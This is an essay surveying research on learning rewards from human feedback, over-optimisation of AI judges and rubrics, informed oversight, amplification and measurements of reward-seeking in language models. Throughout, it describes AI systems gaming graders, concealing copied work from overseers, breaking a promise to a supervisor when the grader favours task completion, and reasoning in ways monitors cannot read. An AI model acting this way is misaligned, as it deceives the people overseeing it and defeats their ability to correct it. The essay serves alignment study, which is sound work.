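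*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that an agent could learn from human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with its environment. People watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one they preferred. A neural network learned to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment, and the agent trained on the predicted reward.

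The agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. For an Atari game, they estimated that computing cost about $25 and human labour about $36 at the US minimum wage. Computing was already a large part of the bill, so reducing the feedback much further would have saved little.

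When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward predictor learned about situations the agent encounters early on and was unreliable later. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

This method's one departure from Christiano's principle is that the agent optimises a prediction of the human judgement, not the judgement itself. In the terms of *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), the prediction replaces the task's reward instead of being added to it, so the theorem about potentials does not apply. The outcome therefore depends on whether the prediction stays accurate.

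Shah doubted that a few evaluations contain enough information to identify the true reward. Suppose one in every 1,000 emails an agent writes reveals a client's secret, and the overseer reads a random 200 out of 20,000. There is an 82% chance that none of the 200 contains a leak. In that case, the feedback would be the same whether the overseer hated leaks or didn't mind them, so no learning algorithm could tell which was true from the feedback alone.

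There are two partial answers. A language model's training text has already taught it a lot about what people want, so it may not need an example to predict that leaks are bad. The overseer can also choose what to judge. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) updated a reward model continually as comparisons arrived and used its uncertainty to choose which answers to compare next. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the resulting model performed as well as one trained on 200,000 collected in advance. However, a larger reward model simulated the human judgments, so real preferences may be harder to learn. Such an algorithm can also select leaks for comparison only if some of the candidate answers contain them.

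In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues combined feedback with demonstrations. Their agents beat imitation alone on seven of nine games and exceeded human performance on two, without using the games' scores. This fits Christiano's advice quite well, since the demonstrations gave the agents a starting point without limiting how well they could play.

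### How accurate the reward has to be

Even an overseer with a huge budget can't produce a reward that captures our preferences perfectly. Christiano suggests that it may be enough to capture them "for all that the agent can tell". If two outcomes have the same expected reward, the agent should be unable to predict which we would prefer.

For example, an agent that books hotels might choose between two that get the same score from the overseer, who doesn't know that one has bedbugs. If the agent doesn't know either, the reward meets the standard. We would prefer the clean hotel, but the agent can't tell which one it is, and a more accurate reward wouldn't help. If the agent has read a guest's complaint that the overseer never saw, the same reward fails the standard, because the agent can predict our preference but training gives it no reason to act on it. If the infested hotel is slightly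 cheaper and so scores slightly higher, training pushes the agent towards it.

Read literally, the standard is too weak. Suppose each outcome's reward were minus its true value. Outcomes with equal rewards would still be equally good, so the agent couldn't predict a preference between them, but it would learn to choose the worst outcome. Christiano presumably assumes that better outcomes get higher rewards. With that assumption, the standard is sensible and much easier to meet than perfection. But whether a reward meets it depends on what the agent knows, so a reward that meets it at the start of training can fail later because the agent has learned more.

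### Learned rewards, AI judges and rubrics

Developers now often use AI for judgements that would be too expensive to collect from people. A reward model, like the predictor from 2017, learns from human choices and then scores as many answers as training requires. An AI judge is a language model that grades answers directly. For tasks such as medical advice, where answers are hard to check, the judge may use a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The reward is then the weighted share of criteria the answer meets.

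All of these are imperfect stand-ins for what people want. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise tends to average out over many answers, but bias doesn't. If a judge scores longer answers higher, training can keep raising the score by making answers longer, even after quality stops improving.

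This leads to over-optimisation. As *RubricArmor* (2026) recounts, Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that training against a learned reward model eventually lowers the score from a separate "gold" reward model that stands in for the truth. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less than the last.

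Yang and colleagues observed the same pattern with rubrics. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a cheap AI judge for the reward. Every 20 steps, the cheap judge and a stronger one graded the model's answers to a separate set of difficult health questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

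The stronger judge is also an imperfect measure of quality, but a constant bias in its grading would shift the whole curve up or down, and couldn't explain why one score fell as the other rose. The model's answers also became more uniform and template-like, which suggests that it had learned what the weaker judge would accept.

Their remedy was to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. On the science questions, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4%. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy.

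Another option is to use the stronger judge for part of the training reward, similar to semi-supervised reinforcement learning. It costs 20 times as much as the cheap judge, so having it also grade 5% of the answers would double the cost of judging. Its scores would then be less useful as an independent check, because the model would learn to exploit its mistakes too.

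## When the agent knows something the overseer does not

In the hotel example, the agent had read a complaint about bedbugs that the overseer had not seen. In the appendix, Christiano discusses such gaps in the overseer's knowledge and how a capable agent might use them. He lists three problems for which he saw no workable approach: informed oversight, capability amplification, and keeping the evaluation secure against reward hacking.

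### How a smarter overseer can know less

Let U(a) be how good an action really is. The overseer can't observe U(a) directly, so the reward B(a) is their best estimate of it. Suppose the overseer knows everything the agent knows, and the two would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. Then

E[B(a) | what the agent knows] = E[U(a) | what the agent knows].

This holds because nobody can expect a better-informed person to correct them in a particular direction. If the agent thinks a plan has a 60% chance of working, it can't expect the overseer to put the chance at 80% on average, because it would then have reason to raise its own estimate to 80%. So the action with the highest expected reward is the action the agent expects to be best.

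The equation can fail when the agent knows something the overseer doesn't. For example, an agent may know that its story is copied, and therefore worth 0, but still expect a reward of 0.8 for it.

A smarter overseer may still not know everything the agent knows about an action, because the agent learns things while producing it. *Informed oversight*, a 2016 wiki article by jessicat, illustrates this with a one-way function, which is quick to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the overseer wants a string that the function produces from an input beginning with 111. The agent picks an input and hands over the result, so it knows whether the input began with 111. If the rest of the input is 128 random bits, an overseer who sees only the result has about 3 × 10³⁸ inputs to search.

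In this case the agent could reveal the input, and the overseer could check it quickly. But jessicat also considers the reverse task, where the overseer wants a string that does *not* come from such an input. An honest agent would pick a string at random, but it could not prove that it had.

Originality is like the reverse task, since an original work is one that the agent did not copy from anything. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that writes novels and may be much less intelligent than the person judging them. It could reword an existing novel just enough to defeat a text search. A reader with both books side by side would notice the copying at once, but the reader doesn't know which book to compare.

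In Christiano's example of the copied picture, the overseer can check which artworks the agent looked up while it painted. If training has stored those artworks in the agent's weights, the overseer has no such record to check, and Christiano thought this case would require new techniques.

### Paying for explanations

One remedy is to have the agent produce a report along with its action. For a novel, the report could list the works it borrows from. Taylor and colleagues attribute the idea to Christiano, and they want the report to be as informative as possible even when it lowers the score of the action. A simple way to train for this is to reward

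B + λ·Info,

where B is the overseer's score for the work after reading the report, Info is how informative the report was, and λ sets how much the information counts. Suppose the agent has three options:

| | B | Info | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original work | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.8 |
| Concealed copying | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Disclosed copying | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 1.2 |

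When λ is small, the agent copies and hides the copying. Above λ = 0.625, it copies and confesses, because the confession adds more to its score than the penalty takes away. It never does original work. Original work and concealed copying have the same Info score, so no value of λ can offset the 0.1 by which the copied work looks better.

Info rewards the agent for having something to reveal. Rewarding accurate reports instead would fix this in principle, but the overseer would have to know whether an empty list of sources is accurate, which is the original problem.

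Detection would help more. If the overseer catches concealed copying with probability q and gives it a B of 0, the average B for copying falls to 0.8 × (1 − q), which is below 0.7 once q exceeds one in eight. With λ at 0.1, original work would then score higher. This assumes the agent can't tell which copies the overseer will catch, since otherwise it would copy only from books the overseer has never heard of.

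Taylor and colleagues point out the further difficulty that nobody knows in general what a report should contain. A list of sources exposes plagiarism but not other offences the designers failed to consider.

### Wei Dai's objections

In the 2019 comments on the essay, Wei Dai doubted that informed oversight was a serious problem and asked why the overseer couldn't give a low score to any action whose rationale it can't see. This would limit the agent to the overseer's level, but amplification could raise that level later.

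Christiano replied that some actions work because of regularities that are very hard to discover, and he thought these regularities might matter a lot for intelligent behaviour. An overseer who rejects all such actions gives up much of what the agent can do. Amplification may eventually let the overseer understand an action that is puzzling today, but by then the agent will have found more sophisticated ones.

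Wei Dai then asked why the overseer couldn't just observe that the action works, without understanding why. Christiano answered that this brings back the original problem, because the agent may know why a result that looks good isn't. For example, an agent that gets a high reward whenever its user appears to have gained resources can learn to create that appearance. The overseer can avoid being fooled this way by rewarding only what they understand, but this sacrifices capability. MONA accepts that loss.

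Christiano also didn't think it was enough to ask the agent for its reasons. The overseer may need to hear why an action is *bad*, which the agent proposing it has no incentive to explain. A second agent could argue the other side, but whether such debates work is an open question. Some of what an agent knows also comes from complicated patterns in its training data that no explanation would bring out. Wei Dai suggested giving the overseer the same data. Christiano agreed that this is a reason to think the problem might be solvable, but saw no guarantee that the overseer would learn everything from the data that the agent had learned in training.

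Wei Dai made his best point when he asked whether the overseer could judge each action as if it had been their own idea. The overseer would sometimes approve a plan with hidden flaws, but they would make the same mistakes when acting alone. Christiano replied that people who devise a sophisticated plan themselves usually understand why it works, unless they got lucky or ran a very powerful search. But he also said that overseers need to rely on reasoning like "things like this have worked before". Wei Dai noted that people who reason that way can fool themselves even without an agent. Someone with a faulty alarm might try several ways of protecting a building, happen on one that only silences the alarm, and keep using it.

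This seems right, and it means the two cases differ only in degree. A person tries a handful of plans, while training reinforces whichever plans score well out of what may be millions.

### Raising the overseer's limit

Capability amplification is supposed to narrow the gap by lifting the human-level limit on the agent's reasoning. Christiano proposes treating "reasoning well" as a short-term task. A person can't judge a forty-year forecast about cancer research, but they can judge in a few minutes whether an earlier trial is a fair comparison or whether a conclusion follows from two results. Once the agent has learned to take such steps well, we can let it take many more than a person would have time for.

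Errors can accumulate over a long chain. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and a single mistake ruins the conclusion, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds only about 37% of the time. The method therefore needs both accurate steps and ways to catch mistakes.

One commenter questioned whether we need reasoning beyond the human level, since a thoughtful person's moral judgement might be good enough. Christiano replied that an overseer also has to understand whether people in a given situation really have adequate control and know what is going on, which is harder than the moral judgement. A powerful optimiser could produce situations that look fine to a human-level judge but aren't. He agreed that human-level reasoning would be enough if nobody else were building anything stronger.

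For informed oversight, amplification must also give the overseer everything the agent knows that is relevant to the action. Making the overseer smarter or giving it more time to think doesn't guarantee this.

The design also depends on how much the overseer sees. A high-bandwidth overseer sees a whole task, such as an entire contract, and can use intuition and experience they couldn't put into words. But a long document might contain something that confuses or manipulates them. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only small pieces, and the system has to build up every judgement from explicit steps.

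If the work is split into small pieces, we could test the human's responses in advance, because there are far fewer short messages than long ones. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000 one-word messages, 10¹² three-word messages and 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ thousand-word messages. But many skills may not break down this way. A translator who hears that a phrase sounds sarcastic may be unable to state rules for recognizing it, so a system made of tiny steps could miss the sarcasm. Hubinger thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive and preferred to filter out strange inputs. Wei Dai remembered Christiano as evenly split between the two approaches.

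### Flaws in the evaluation

Christiano's first defence against reward hacking is to inspect an action before carrying it out. This is in tension with his earlier suggestion that the overseer may execute the action and observe the short-term results before scoring it. Inspection also doesn't stop attacks that the overseer fails to recognise or attacks that do damage when the overseer looks at them.

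Christiano's main hope is an overseer who is smarter than the agent and can see some of its thinking. An attacker normally has the advantage because it needs only one of the weak points a defender has to protect. An overseer who can see which weak point the agent is choosing to target can concentrate on defending it.

Wei Dai objected that the agent may never make such a choice. As in the safety case for imitation, training can reinforce an answer that happens to exploit a blind spot. The agent hasn't planned an attack in that case, so an overseer who looks for a plan won't find one.

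Hubinger called this a real concern and suggested looking at the history of training. If developers save versions of the agent as it trains, an amplified copy of an earlier version can inspect later ones for a developing flaw. Developers then go back to just before the flaw appeared and retrain. If oversight works up to some point and fails from then on, a binary search through 1,000 saved versions can find that point in about ten inspections. An overseer who is unsure about a version can also send it back for more training in transparency.

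This works only if flaws develop gradually and the overseer is not so easy to fool that training can reach a flaw without first producing anything that looks wrong. Hubinger thought that training would be slow and continuous enough for this, and less clever than the agent it produces. Wei Dai countered that a simple process with enough computing power may eventually find every flaw, and that future training methods might jump straight to one. Hubinger explained when to look for a flaw, but when asked what the inspection would consist of, he said that this was the hard part and still very open.

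### Does the agent want the reward?

Much of this discussion treats the agent as trying to get reward. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this is usually a mistake, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If an agent gets a reward for putting away rubbish, training reinforces its habits of recognising and picking up rubbish. Training doesn't automatically create thoughts about reward, and it can't reinforce such thoughts if the agent had none to begin with.

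Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. He accepts that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but says it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward, such as tidy rooms. He points out that evolution selected for passing on genes but didn't produce people who care mainly about that.

Turner's objection leaves the problem of informed oversight mostly intact. If concealed copying gets a reward of 0.8 and original work gets 0.7, training makes copying more common whether or not the agent cares about reward. But it does change what we predict in new situations. An agent with a habit of copying may keep copying when the grading changes, while an agent that wants a high score will switch to whatever the new grader rewards.

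Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for that kind of switching. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader prefers one style of code and another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Their blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

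grader gap = rate of a style when the grader likes it − rate when the grader dislikes it.

Using two parties with opposite tastes matters. Otherwise, a model might write in the grader's style only because the documents mentioned that style often, or because it assumed the user would like it too.

Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap grew from early to late training when the grader was one of the parties, and changed much less when it wasn't. The increase was clear on short programming problems, but results were mixed on two of the four main evaluations, and the researchers don't know why.

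They also tried it with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents about task completion didn't teach it to break promises. The rate fell strikingly far when the version believed that the grader valued honesty, even though the same documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task finished.

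Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. For one style of code, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. They also trained models to favour a chosen party, and the method usually identified that party. However, a model trained to favour users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

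This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about the grader. It isn't quite evidence of a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because the measure doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for some other purpose. Turner had also allowed for a result like this. In a 2023 note, he limited the essay to certain common training algorithms, said he hadn't analysed models that start from pretraining on text, and suggested that varied training might reinforce thoughts about reward.

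His point about variety has since become a mathematical hypothesis. Working out what the grader wants helps with almost any task, unlike a habit of picking up rubbish, which helps with only one kind. If training covers 100 equally common kinds of task, working out what the grader wants has up to 100 times as many chances to be reinforced, which can make up for being rare at the start. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the less likely reward-seeking thoughts are at first, the more diverse training has to be before they dominate. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training set-ups. Such measurements could replace much of the argument about what training "should" produce.

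In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the original finding, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker.

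### Finding out what a model knows

Christiano returned to informed oversight in 2021 with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, in an Alignment Research Center report called *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. Under some plans, the cameras would still show the diamond after a thief has taken it. The AI's internal model may represent the theft even though the predicted video looks fine.

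Suppose we train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the AI's internal state. We can grade its answers only when people know the truth, and in those cases a reporter that translates what the AI knows gives the same answers as one that works out what a person would conclude from the video. The two differ only when the video is misleading and people can't tell, and there we have no correct answers to train on. This restatement makes it clearer why rewarding explanations fails, since an explanation can satisfy the overseer without containing what the agent knows.

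The overseer needs to know the facts that the agent's computation relies on, though, not everything about how the computation works. Christiano compared the problem to linear regression, the standard way to fit a straight line to data. A fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, even though fitting it is much easier than choosing its slope by hand.

Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, has moved in a compatible direction. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding its models' mechanisms, but now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted actions.

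One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to what it knows. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An overseer who relies on written reasoning sees less of the thinking that Christiano hoped they could watch. Tools that read a model's internal activity could reveal some of what is missing. The diamond example applies to these tools too, because researchers can check their readings in cases they already understand, but informed oversight depends on the readings being right in cases they don't.
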